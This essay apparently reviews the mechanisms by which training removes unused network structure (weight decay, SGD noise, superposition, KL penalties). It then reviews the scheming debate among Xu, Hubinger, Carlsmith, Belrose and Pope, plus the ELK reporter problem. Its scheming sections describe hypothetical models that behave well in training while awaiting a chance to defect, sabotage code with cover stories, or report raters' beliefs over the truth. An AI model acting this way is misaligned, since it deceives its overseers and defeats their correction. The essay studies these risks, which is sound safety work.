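Shrinking weights doesn't always weaken what they compute. Olmo 3 normalizes the outputs of its layers, dividing them by their root-mean-square size. Suppose a layer outputs 3 for a used feature and 1 for an unused one. If weight decay halves both, the normalized outputs stay the same, because (1.5, 0.5) and (3, 1) have the same proportions. The unused feature becomes weaker after normalization only if gradients maintain the used one, so that the layer outputs 3 and 0.5.

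Adam can amplify the effect of a small, steady slope. It divides the average slope by the slope's typical size, so a weight with a steady slope of 10^−4 moves as fast as one with a steady slope of 10^−2, at about η per step. For a weight of size 0.05 and a decay of 0.1, that is 200 times faster than decay would move it. Adam could therefore push much harder against an abstraction that slightly lowers reward on nearly every batch than the size of the reduction suggests. The slope has to be steady, however, and policy gradients are very noisy. If the slope's average is a thousandth of its random variation, Adam moves the weight at roughly a thousandth of the full speed. Adam also amplifies slopes far below ε very little, and a slope of exactly zero not at all.

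### Noise from small batches

Random batches can remove an idle component that a smooth descent would leave alone. Take the idle colour unit again, with *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. Colour is unrelated to the answer overall, but in a particular batch the red shapes may happen to be the ones the network gets wrong. Let *g* be the slope of the batch's loss with respect to the product *uv*. One step of plain SGD changes *u* to *u* − η*gv* and *v* to *v* − η*gu*. Squaring and subtracting gives

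new (*u*² − *v*²) = (1 − η²*g*²) · old (*u*² − *v*²)

The noise knocks *v* off zero, colour starts to disturb the answers, and the loss pushes back on both weights. Over many steps *uv* stays near zero while the difference of the squares shrinks, so the whole unit fades away. With η = 0.1 and *g* around 0.1, the difference falls by about one part in 10,000 per step, which is quick by the standards of image training. With η = 10^−6 it falls by one part in 10^14. If the unit is inactive on the training inputs, *g* is always zero and nothing happens at any learning rate. (The formula is for plain SGD. Adam would change the speeds.)

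*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of this kind of removal, describing when noise pulls SGD into the invariant manifolds of the previous section, where a unit has vanished or two units have become identical. Near such a manifold, the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from it, which pulls SGD inwards. The distance behaves like a number repeatedly multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The number's expected value stays the same, but one multiplication by each leaves 0.75 of the original, and ten by each leave about 0.06.

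In one dimension, with the region at zero, the pull wins if

*L*″(0) + ½*D*″(0) > 0

where *L*″(0) is the curvature of the loss and *D*″(0) measures how fast the noise grows with distance. The noise term is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. A negative *L*″(0) means that the loss would fall if the weight moved away from zero, so with enough noise SGD can remove a unit that would have been useful. For a single unit whose training answers carry random errors of size ζ, Chen and colleagues derive a threshold. If the unit responds to small inputs with slope 1, collapse sets in when

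ηζ²/2 > |Σ*xy*| / Σ*x*²

The right-hand side measures how well the unit's input *x* predicts the answer *y*. At η = 0.1 and ζ = 1, noise eliminates any unit whose signal is below 0.05. The signal for colour is zero, so any amount of noise eliminates a colour unit. This theorem supports step 3 more directly than any other result here, but it guarantees collapse only for weights that start near zero.

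Collapse also occurs in real networks. Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and found large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units. Accuracy levelled off after 10,000 steps, but further training at a learning rate of 0.1 kept reducing the number of distinct units. Merging units is a limited kind of removal, though. If a hundred units with slightly different versions of a shape signal become identical, the network loses those differences but still carries the shape signal.

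The conditions are also far from those of feedback-based training. The theory approximates SGD by a continuous random process and leaves out transformers for simplicity, though Chen and colleagues expect much of it to carry over. Their account of learning-rate schedules is a bigger problem for step 3. When the learning rate drops, the threshold drops too, and some patterns that noise had held at zero begin to grow. Moving from pretraining to a much lower learning rate should therefore weaken this force.

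Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, prove a stronger result for a narrower case, linear networks with at least three layers of weights, trained with weight decay to fill in missing entries of a table. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns in it. If the weight decay and learning rate are small enough, SGD has some chance of jumping from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one and no chance of jumping back. Given unlimited time, it is certain to make the jump.

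A jump requires SGD to draw entries from only a few columns, by chance, for long enough that decay shrinks the weights for all the other columns. The loss can then hardly act on those weights, because the gradient for each layer contains the product of the other layers. Decay therefore keeps them small permanently, even when SGD draws from the neglected columns again. The chance sequence has to last for roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, and Wang and Jacot admit that the waiting time "can easily be absurdly large". Their proof also assumes that SGD draws each example independently, whereas developers normally shuffle the data and go through all of it.

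Wang and Jacot trained a network on three entries of a two-by-two table, with 1 and 1 on the diagonal and 0.25 below it. Filling the gap with 4 gives a table of rank one. At a learning rate of 0.2 and a decay of 0.1, the network jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. They also branched off copies at various times and trained them at a learning rate of 0.02 and a decay of 0.001. Copies made before the jump kept rank two, and those made after it kept rank one. The gentler phase therefore preserved the structure each copy started with, whether or not it was needed, which is a small-scale version of what the weight-decay calculation predicts for post-training. With enough time, the jumps also remove structure the data require, continuing below the required rank until only one pattern is left.

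Noise can also drive a network out of solutions that treat each example separately. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) approximates the loss near a solution by a quadratic and analyses whether SGD stays there. Among solutions with equal curvature, those in which many examples rely on the same features remain stable at higher learning rates, whereas SGD more easily leaves a solution in which a two-layer network memorises each example with its own unit. This favours abstractions that many computations share over memorised exceptions. An unused abstraction adds no curvature, so it doesn't affect stability.

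### Learning something else

Pope and Belrose's argument about reusing circuitry relies on a different mechanism, in which new learning changes weights that older abstractions also use. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and a gradient update changes the layer's response to a new input direction by an amount *d*. The same update changes the response to an old direction by *d* times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The old response stays the same if they are at right angles, but changes by a tenth of *d* if the cosine is 0.1, even if no training input contains the old direction.

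Most pairs of directions in a large network are nearly at right angles. Each layer of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model passes on 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. One new lesson would therefore hardly disturb an unrelated abstraction. The random effects of a thousand unrelated lessons of size 1 would partly cancel, leaving a change of about √1000 × 0.016, or roughly 0.5. Abstractions related to the lessons overlap with them more and would change sooner. These changes affect how later layers respond to the old direction, whether or not the abstraction is useful, and earlier layers may go on producing the abstraction as before.

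Training can reuse an old component only if the gradient would turn it into something useful. That can happen if the component is active on training inputs where the network still makes errors, and its inputs contain information about those errors. Whether training reshapes the old component or starts using an idle one depends on which has the larger gradient, and an active component may well have an advantage. This makes the reuse argument more plausible than the argument from simplicity, but it applies only to components that receive such a gradient.

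Limited space also creates pressure to remove abstractions a network does not need. Networks can represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose colour has strength *k* and its direction overlaps by 0.3 with the direction from which the network reads shape. Colour then adds an error of ±0.3*k* to the shape signal, which raises the average squared error by 0.09*k*², even if colour had seemed neutral. Gradient descent can reduce this error by weakening colour or by tilting the readout until colour no longer affects it. If the network has spare directions, the tilt adds no error and colour survives, but if the space is full, the tilt makes some other feature interfere with the shape signal.

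The penalty also depends on how often the feature is active. If colour appeared in one picture in a thousand, the average penalty would be 0.00009*k*², and if it never appeared in training, the penalty would be zero. Crowding therefore puts the most pressure on unneeded abstractions that are active on many training prompts, and very little on those active only in rare situations.

### The KL penalty

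Many recipes for feedback-based training include a term that works against removing learned structure. Training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence of the trained model π from the starting model π_ref. This divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's own responses. *DCPO* (2025) describes the term's purpose as keeping the model from moving too far from the starting model.

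The penalty turns a neutral behaviour into one that is worth keeping. If the starting model opened with "Certainly" 80% of the time and random updates have brought that down to 50%, the divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22

and the gradient now points back towards 80%. In a group where all responses earn the same reward, this pull is the only gradient left, as *ExTra* notes.

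A penalty can also preserve behaviour that lowers reward, provided the loss isn't large relative to the penalty coefficient β. At the optimum, if a response earns Δ less reward than the alternative, its original odds are multiplied by e^(−Δ/β). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports β = 0.1 for a 32-billion-weight model, so a response that earns 0.1 less keeps 37% of its original odds. At β = 0.001, the value in *RL Excursions*, the same loss practically eliminates the behaviour, while a loss of 0.001 again leaves 37%. The penalty compares outputs on training prompts, so it doesn't directly protect an abstraction that doesn't affect those outputs.

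Some recent recipes omit the penalty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets it to zero, citing evidence that it can hurt when the reward is exact, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also omits it. A model trained without the penalty doesn't necessarily move far. In the *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for images and video, the divergence stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps with no penalty. How far post-training moves a language model's weights has to be measured.

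### The forces compared

| Force | What it removes | How fast | In post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss or reward | Effects that cost reward on training inputs, sometimes leaving the abstraction behind | Fast at first, then slower as the behaviour becomes rare | Yes, but it does nothing to inactive or neutral components |
| Weight decay | Any weight that gradients don't renew | Down to 37% in 1/(ηλ) steps: 25,000 in one model's pretraining | Negligible: 100 million steps in the same model's GRPO phase |
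| Noise from small batches | Units with a weak signal; differences between similar units | In the two-weight model, in proportion to η² | Very weak at learning rates near 10^−6, and absent for inactive components |
| Rank jumps | Whole patterns, including useful ones | After a wait that may be enormous | Unlikely; the proof covers deep linear networks only |
| Overwriting | Whatever overlaps with new learning | In proportion to the overlap and the amount learned | Yes, to an extent that depends on how much the weights move |
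| Crowding under superposition | Active features that disturb useful ones | In proportion to the squared overlap and how often the feature is active | Yes, if the feature is active on training prompts and space is short |
| KL penalty | Nothing; it restores the starting model's outputs | In proportion to β | In some recipes |

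## Arguments from simplicity about hidden goals

Most of the debate about scheming concerns the goals that training might build into a model or remove from it, and it has proceeded largely without measurements. People have used simplicity to argue for opposite conclusions. Some argue that training should prefer a model that just wants to do its task, because a model with a hidden goal must also work out why it should behave well and when it can stop. Others argue that many goals would lead a capable model to behave well in training, and that the simplest of these is unlikely to be the one its developers intended. Both could be correct, since the first argument is about how much reasoning a model must do and the second is about how simple its goal is. The outcome would then depend on which difference is larger, and on whether training responds to either.

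### How simplicity could favour a hidden goal

Mark Xu set out an early version of the case for scheming in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020), drawing on conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Xu considers models that already optimize for the training objective and asks why they might do so. He borrows an analogy that compares them to people who do what the Christian God wants. Jesus wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to follow the Bible, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal obeys because he expects to go to heaven. Very few sets of desires would make someone a Jesus or a Luther, but anyone who shares Pascal's beliefs about God has a reason to obey, whatever else they want. Xu infers that a model picked at random from those that optimize for the objective would probably be a Pascal.

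He then argues, on grounds that don't depend on simplicity, that gradient descent makes this outcome more likely. Once a model's goal agrees with the objective in 99% of cases, correcting the goal helps in only 1% of them, so the pressure to correct it is weak. But better knowledge of the world still improves the model's score, and for a model that learns from text, this includes knowledge of how SGD works. If the model comes to understand its training well enough to behave well on purpose, its goal no longer affects its score, and gradient descent stops correcting it.

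Xu also lists ways he could be wrong. Developers could keep training the model on examples chosen to expose the difference between its goal and the training objective, although a model that behaves well on purpose would do well on those too. Or the model might care only about the current training episode, and so have no reason to behave well for the sake of later opportunities. Here Xu does appeal to simplicity, because he thinks training is more likely to produce the goal "care about apples" than the longer goal "care about apples in this episode but not in others".

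Joe Carlsmith examined these arguments at length in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He distinguishes the claim that schemers are more numerous from the claim that an individual schemer is simpler. The second claim rests on the much wider range of goals a schemer can have. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a model that does well without scheming has to value gold coins, reward, or something that closely tracks them. A schemer can do well while valuing almost anything in the future beyond the current episode, so training might produce a schemer with a very simple goal.

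Hubinger's 2022 version, as Carlsmith describes it, treats a model's complexity as a sum:

complexity of the model = world model + optimization procedure + goal

Comparing models only by the simplicity of their goals assumes that they all have the same world model and optimization procedure, which Carlsmith doubts. A schemer also has to reason about why reward is useful and when to defect, and this may require additional weights.

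### Two ways simplicity could matter

Hubinger measures simplicity by how long the network's algorithm would be if written in a language such as Python. Carlsmith is unsure whether the choice of language is harmless. He prefers to count the weights the network uses to encode the algorithm, because weights are a resource that SGD has to work with. Like Belrose and Pope, he warns against using "simple" to mean "likely", since people who call schemers simple sometimes mean only that there are many of them.

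Simplicity could influence training in two ways. It might help a model earn reward, because a smaller goal frees weights for other uses, or SGD might favour simpler models even among those that earn the same reward. Carlsmith gives more weight to the first. He compares the problem to predicting which house somebody will buy when they are looking hard for the cheapest one but also have some poorly understood preferences, and says he would look at the price.

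The evidence that random networks favour simple functions concerns the other possibility. It is hard to apply here because nobody has measured the complexity of the functions that a schemer and its honest counterpart compute. Carlsmith also gives a reason to doubt that the bias extends to goals. SGD may work well because it favours simple patterns and the real world is full of them, which would explain why it finds simple descriptions of the world. But a goal doesn't describe anything, so there is no true goal that a preference for simplicity would help to find.

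### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith estimates the saving for a model with a trillion weights. Suppose 1% of them encode concepts as complex as honesty, and the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most

10^12 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 1,000,000 weights

Replacing honesty with a goal that takes a single weight would save 999,999 of them, or about a millionth of the model.

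Even this is far too generous, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to know what its trainers want in order to provide it. The relevant measure is therefore how much complexity is added by using a concept as a goal when the model already has that concept. One way to picture this is a goal slot containing a pointer that says "pursue that", where "that" refers to a concept stored elsewhere. It isn't obvious why a pointer to a complicated concept should be more complex than a pointer to a simple one.

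Specifying a complex goal could take more bits than specifying a simple one if the model kept its concepts in something like a numbered list, with simple concepts near the top. In Carlsmith's example, pleasure is number 15, which takes 4 bits to write, and the Japanese aesthetic ideal of wabi-sabi is number 125,355, which takes 17. With 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, a pointer to one of them needs no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one weight to store, a schemer with the shortest possible pointer would save at most about 50 of the model's trillion weights.

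Savings of this size seem very unlikely to affect reward. Suppose a model's loss is proportional to its number of weights raised to the power −0.1. Freeing a millionth of the weights would then lower the loss by about one part in ten million, and freeing 50 weights in a model with a trillion would lower it by about five parts in a trillion. The random variation in loss between small batches is vastly larger.

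The argument also implies that if SGD selects strongly for simple goals and the route it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever it was trained on. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is trained on tasks about gold coins and ends up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. He is sceptical of this result, and most stories about scheming involve goals with some connection to training. A defender could reply that concepts prominent in training are simpler to use as goals. But the intended goal and reward itself are among the most prominent concepts in training, so they would become simpler to use as well.

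Strong selection for simple goals would also undermine one of the motives for scheming. A model might behave well in training to prevent its goal from being changed. If SGD keeps simplifying the goal anyway, the model has less to gain by behaving well. Anyone who thinks simplicity favours schemers therefore has to explain why the pressure that creates the simple goal doesn't also discourage scheming.

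### What scheming costs

The argument against scheming is that it requires extra reasoning. According to Carlsmith, every schemer has to conclude that good behaviour in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to defect. It may also try to undermine its overseers in the meantime, for example by inserting flaws into code, which requires plans, cover stories and a lot of care.

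A model with a hidden goal might find it easy to decide to behave well, but knowing when to stop behaving well is likely to be harder, particularly if developers keep staging false opportunities. Carlsmith compares the model's situation to planning a coup in a police state where the police control much of what people see and constantly try to trap them. A model that checks too little whether an opportunity is real risks being caught, or waiting so long that its developers find out how to prevent its plans. A model that checks too much has less capacity left for its task and gets less reward.

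Carlsmith roughly estimates the computation needed for the least demanding part of scheming, which is concluding that it should behave well. If a network with 1,000 layers performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and spends ten of them reaching this conclusion before it begins the task, scheming uses 0.1% of its computation. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the weights. Avoiding scheming would therefore save a thousand times more in percentage terms, which seems likely to matter more, and Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantages of scheming probably outweigh the benefits.

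The comparison has weaknesses, several of which Carlsmith points out himself. It sets a percentage of computation against a percentage of weights, and nobody has established how to convert one into the other. The network could do some of this reasoning in parallel with its task, with little penalty. A model with a memory, or one that writes out its reasoning before answering, need not decide again on every input. Both quantities may also be too small to affect training. Carlsmith thinks they could easily be outweighed by choices such as how much space a model has for its reasoning or how early its developers stop training.

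He also considers the possibility, without giving it much weight, that a model does a task better if it wants to do the task for its own sake. If two equally clever people have to stack bricks in the desert for a million years, the one who loves stacking bricks will probably outperform the one who wants the wages. By analogy, a model with many small habits and tastes related to its task might score better than one that works out everything it does from a distant goal.

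One of Carlsmith's footnotes contains what may be the best argument for step 3 in this debate. A schemer could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour directly, SGD might fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it, so that the model behaves well for no further reason. Gradient descent would strengthen the stored conclusion because it earns reward more quickly than the full chain of reasoning. But if the old goal no longer affects any answer in training, its gradient is zero, and after pretraining the other forces that might remove it are very weak. The model could therefore behave well but keep the unused goal, and its safety would depend on whether some later situation made that goal active again.

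### The parody about memorization

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope's main objection to the counting argument is that it gives the wrong answer about whether trained networks generalize. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training examples can do anything on other inputs. There are far more ways to memorize, so by the same logic SGD should nearly always produce a network that memorizes.

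Their example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Requiring correct answers on the 992 training problems shortens this number by only about 4,300 digits. The network learned to add even though almost all the remaining functions give useless answers to new problems.

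Networks can also learn bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded image classifiers for failing on a separate set of pictures. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training pictures but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, although it passed close to many of the bad solutions. The number of functions of each kind is therefore a very poor guide to what SGD finds. Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

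Carlsmith accepts that the parody shows something about SGD but not that it shows much about scheming. In a comment on the essay, he imagines that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, so Chinese is a reasonable guess for what he ate. If we then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we can conclude that counting options ignores his preferences about leisure, but we have little reason to think he dislikes Chinese food. Similarly, the success of neural networks is evidence against scheming only if SGD favours a property that networks which generalize have and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but whether schemers lack it is the question in dispute.

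Carlsmith makes what he calls a hazy counting argument, which he admits is informal. He argues that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody gives a good reason why training would avoid it. He doesn't rely on a strict count either, because training could overcome a very large difference in numbers. If there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal (a ratio he made up), and each step of gradient descent could halve the range of possibilities, 100 steps would be enough, and large training runs have many thousands.

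In a second parody, aimed at simplicity, Belrose and Pope argue that simplicity should favour memorizing, because a network that memorizes can compute something very simple, such as a constant, outside its training set. Carlsmith replies that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function isn't simple. In the addition example, "add the numbers" is a short rule, but "add the numbers if the problem is on this list, and otherwise answer zero" has to include the list, and specifying 992 problems out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits.

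This reply also implies that an argument from simplicity against scheming would have to show that the schemer's rule is complex for the model in question. A schemer also switches its behaviour, but it follows a rule something like "behave well unless defecting would now succeed" rather than a list. This rule would be very long for a model that has no concept of training, oversight or success, but it could be quite short for a model that already has these concepts from reading about them.

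Belrose and Pope offer some positive evidence that SGD disfavours schemers. They cite a bias towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer would behave very differently in response to subtle cues. They also describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. Both points have some force for a network that must decide in one pass. But language models already change their answers completely when "not" is added to a question, because their training rewards it. And a model that writes out its reasoning can follow a long chain one step at a time, even if each pass is shallow.

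### Counting algorithms instead of functions

In the discussion that followed the parody, Hubinger replied that no one should have been counting functions. He counts algorithms instead, for instance as infinite strings of 0s and 1s that start with a program and continue with arbitrary filler. Each extra bit in a program halves the share of strings that begin with it.

Counted this way, the rule for addition beats the rule with the list of exceptions by a factor of about 2^18,000. The count correctly predicts that networks learn to add, so the parody fails. But short programs dominate the count, so schemers will be more numerous only if their programs are shorter, or if there are enough of them at each length to make up for being longer. The count no longer supports scheming independently of the argument from simplicity, because both depend on the same unknown program lengths.

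Belrose disagreed and questioned whether there is any fact about which algorithm a network implements beyond its weights and the function it computes. She also objected that counting strings describes Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of learning that weighs every possible program, which no physical computer could do. She argued that people who want to count what neural networks are likely to do should use a mathematical description of actual networks, such as the Gaussian processes that approximate very wide ones. Hubinger agreed that this would be the right kind of count, though neither side produced a calculation. He said the difficulty is connecting such low-level descriptions with a high-level property like deception.

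They also disagree about what a goal is. Hubinger's sum has a separate term for the goal, as if a developer could replace it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce a separable goal like this, because an engine that could serve any goal has to carry information that is useless for its present one, and networks generally do better when the whole network adapts to the task. On their view, a model has many habits that different contexts trigger, and people later describe some of these patterns as goals. Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. Someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and believe the ticket will get them there, and a model that plans in the same way really has a goal.

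If Belrose and Pope are right about this, Hubinger's version of the simplicity argument has no basis, because there is no separate goal that could be simple. The argument that training will remove a hidden goal also becomes harder to state, because the network would have no single component to remove, only tendencies to behave in various ways, including some for situations that never occur in training.

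A version of the dispute returned in 2025 with the publication of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An analogy people used at the time compared training data to a drawn outline, and the possible AIs to many strange shapes that all fit it. A critic objected online that networks favour simple functions, so the existence of many complicated alternatives is no reason to expect a strange result. He cited evidence that training is quite regular. Researchers have found paths of continuously low loss between the results of separate runs, and models trained on different data often develop compatible representations.

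A defender of the book replied that the simplest function that fits the data may not be the one the developers had in mind. The critic agreed that this was the real question, and said he had never claimed that it was easy to give a superintelligent AI the right goals. Image classifiers, for example, often rely on pixel patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the label. These patterns arise regularly from the training data, although no developer intended them. A strong simplicity bias makes the outcome of training more predictable in principle, but predicting it still requires knowing which rule is simplest for the network.

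### Whether gradient descent would dismantle a plot

Pope and Belrose's other argument, that gradient descent would take a murder plot apart and reuse its circuitry, does not depend on how many goals there are or how simple they are. Byrnes responds in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of other thoughts in the meantime don't necessarily overwrite it, so the argument evidently fails for brains. He guesses that the brain revises desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent.

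Belrose answered in the comments that she saw no reason to expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and asked how anyone knows that it isn't doing so. She also denied that her arguments apply only to language models, saying they should hold wherever developers can adjust a system's internals directly.

The human example is weak evidence about neural networks, since Byrnes attributes it to a difference between humans and neural networks. But Belrose's question also applies to gradient descent, because even a precise reward system cannot reinforce or discourage a desire that never affects what somebody does.

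Samin objects more directly in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* that a capable model with any of a wide range of goals would realise it needs a high score and get one, so reward can't distinguish between these goals. He also sees no reason why a model's old goals, good or bad, should carry over when training replaces its algorithms with better ones.

Whether training removes a hidden goal depends on what the goal does during training. If it has no effect on the model's outputs, its gradient is zero and nothing removes it. If it lowers the reward, perhaps because the model plots when it should be working or because signs of the plot appear in its answers, gradient descent will weaken whatever causes the loss, as Pope and Belrose expect. This effect would be weaker for a model that plots only when doing so barely lowers the reward.

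In the remaining case, which worries people most, the model behaves well because of its hidden goal. If a researcher removed the goal, the model would lose its reason to try and its reward would fall. The model therefore needs the goal, and step 4 is false for it. Training might still replace the goal with a more direct motive, along the lines of Carlsmith's footnote, but only if the replacement earned more reward at some point along the way. Samin's claim that reward can't distinguish between goals is strictly true only if the goals all produce the same answers on every training input.

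### Truth and what the rater believes

A hidden goal is hard to use as a test of step 4 because nobody knows whether current training produces one. A model of the rater's beliefs is a clearer test case. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera and want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They train it on questions whose answers they believe they know.

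A reporter can do well on such questions in two general ways. An honest reporter looks up what the AI itself has worked out about the diamond. Another kind predicts what a person watching the camera would believe, and says that. The two give identical answers as long as the people are right. But if a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the honest reporter answers no when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the other answers yes. The people doing the training see a diamond on the screen, so they reward "yes".

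Suppose raters mark 1,000 answers and get 50 of them wrong. In 30 cases they make a random slip, such as pressing the wrong button. In the other 20, something misleads them in a predictable way, as the photograph does. The honest reporter earns reward on 950 answers. A reporter that predicts the raters' beliefs can't foresee the random slips either, but it matches the raters on the 20 predictable mistakes and so earns reward on 970 answers, two percentage points more. This advantage comes only from predictable errors, so it depends more on how systematic the raters' errors are than on how often they make them.

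Two percentage points are a large difference compared with the quantities in the argument about goals, and saving a millionth of the weights could not make up for it. A KL penalty would not protect the honest answer either. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, a difference of one unit of reward multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by e^10, or about 22,000, so even a model that was initially very likely to answer truthfully would end up saying "yes" on those 20 questions.

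Honesty may not be simpler than saying what a human would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried that an honest reporter has to translate the AI's concepts into human ones. That translation may grow more complicated as the AI's understanding does, while predicting a human's beliefs requires only a model of a human. But a language model has already learned a lot about both what is true and what people believe. If Carlsmith is right that using an existing concept adds very little complexity, the difference in simplicity could be negligible, and whether the model learns to report the truth or what people believe would depend on the reward.

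If the raters never made predictable mistakes, the two reporters would earn the same reward and modelling the rater would become unneeded. That alone would not remove it. To push a model away from reporting what raters believe, developers need cases in which doing so costs reward. Suppose they check a fraction *a* of the questions on which raters are predictably wrong, reward the true answer when they check, and subtract a penalty *K* for the false one. On these questions the honest reporter earns *a* on average, and the other earns (1 − *a*) − *aK*. Honesty earns more only if

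*a* > 1/(2 + *K*)

Developers would have to catch more than half of their raters' predictable mistakes if there were no extra penalty, and more than a tenth if the penalty were 8. Even if they did, gradient descent would change how the model answers these questions, but the model could keep its concept of what a rater believes for the many other tasks that require knowing what somebody thinks.

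## Experiments on which of several workable rules a network learns

It is hard to tell which of two goals is simpler for a network, because nobody can yet write down how the network would represent them. With images or artificial data, researchers can test step 1 directly by building a training set that several rules fit and checking which rule the network learns. Networks often learn the simplest rule available, sometimes to a surprising degree, but which rule they learn also depends on the amount of training data and the optimizer.

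### A harder rule that goes unused

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, ranked features by how many straight cuts each needs to separate two classes. A feature that is a single number needs one cut if every positive example lies above zero and every negative one below. It needs four if the examples lie in five alternating bands (positive, negative, positive and so on). In one of their datasets, each example had 50 features, one that needed a single cut and 49 that needed four. Any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly.

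To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled some of them, replacing each test example's value with the value from another example chosen at random. A scrambled feature varies as much as before but is no longer related to the class. They measured the effect by AUC, a score for how well the network's outputs separate the two classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the one-cut feature reduced the AUC to 0.5. Scrambling the other 49 together left it at 1.0 and barely changed the network's confidence in its answers. The result was the same with 249 harder features and a network 2,000 units wide.

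The networks could have learned the harder features. When Shah and colleagues removed the one-cut feature from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the remaining features. In a version with real images, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers also used only the digit, the simpler feature, although a network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time. Scrambling shows only which features affect the answers, so the classifiers may still have encoded the photographs.

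They also proved a theorem for a network with one hidden layer, one easy feature, one three-band feature and many irrelevant inputs. After training, the weights on the easy feature are roughly √*d* times as large as those on the three-band feature, where *d* is the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band feature hardly move from their random starting values. The network therefore never learns the harder rule, so it has nothing to discard. This is what one would expect from a bias against acquiring complexity.

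This bias makes the network fragile. If the easy feature stops tracking the class, performance falls to chance even though 49 good features remain. Small, deliberate changes to the input can also fool the network. A classifier that averaged 50 equally well-separated features would have a boundary about seven times (√50) as far from a typical example, because an attacker would have to shift many features at once. When the researchers computed a single small change that would fool a network on most inputs, over 99% of the change fell on the easy feature. The same change also fooled networks of different designs, since they had all learned the same rule.

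Networks can rely on the easy feature even when it is less accurate than the harder ones. In another dataset, it predicted the class only 95% of the time, while each of the harder features, now with seven bands, predicted it perfectly. The networks still scored only about 95% on new examples. They scored at least 98% on their training examples, so they had presumably memorised many of the cases that the easy feature couldn't settle. The researchers searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay without fixing the problem, though they say this doesn't prove that no form of SGD could. Belrose's remark that gradient descent favours the simplest solution which performs well is, if anything, too weak here, because the networks relied on a simple rule when more accurate ones were available.

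### What networks learn first

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) also studied simplicity bias in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, following networks through training to see which properties of the data they relied on at each stage. The paper classes these properties by order. For images, first-order statistics are the average value of each pixel within a class, and second-order statistics also include how pairs of pixels vary together. Recognising an object's shape generally requires higher-order statistics.

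They altered the inputs in two ways. First, they edited pictures from one class to have the low-order statistics of another, changing the pixels as little as possible. A photograph of a dog edited towards the goldfish class still looks like a dog with slightly redder fur, but a network that relies on low-order statistics should classify it as a goldfish. Second, they generated fake pictures that had the low-order statistics of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. The fakes based on CIFAR-10 photographs look nothing like aeroplanes or cats to a person.

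The networks trained on ordinary photographs for 65,536 steps. After about 1,000 steps, one family of networks assigned over 40% of the pictures with grafted second-order statistics to the class those statistics came from, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy on fakes with only first-order statistics peaked early, while accuracy on fakes with second-order statistics peaked later and higher. On some datasets, networks early in training did better on fakes made of independent pixels than on real pictures. By the end, accuracy on the fakes had often fallen below chance. The main runs used AdamW, and the researchers added SGD runs to check that the result did not depend on the optimizer.

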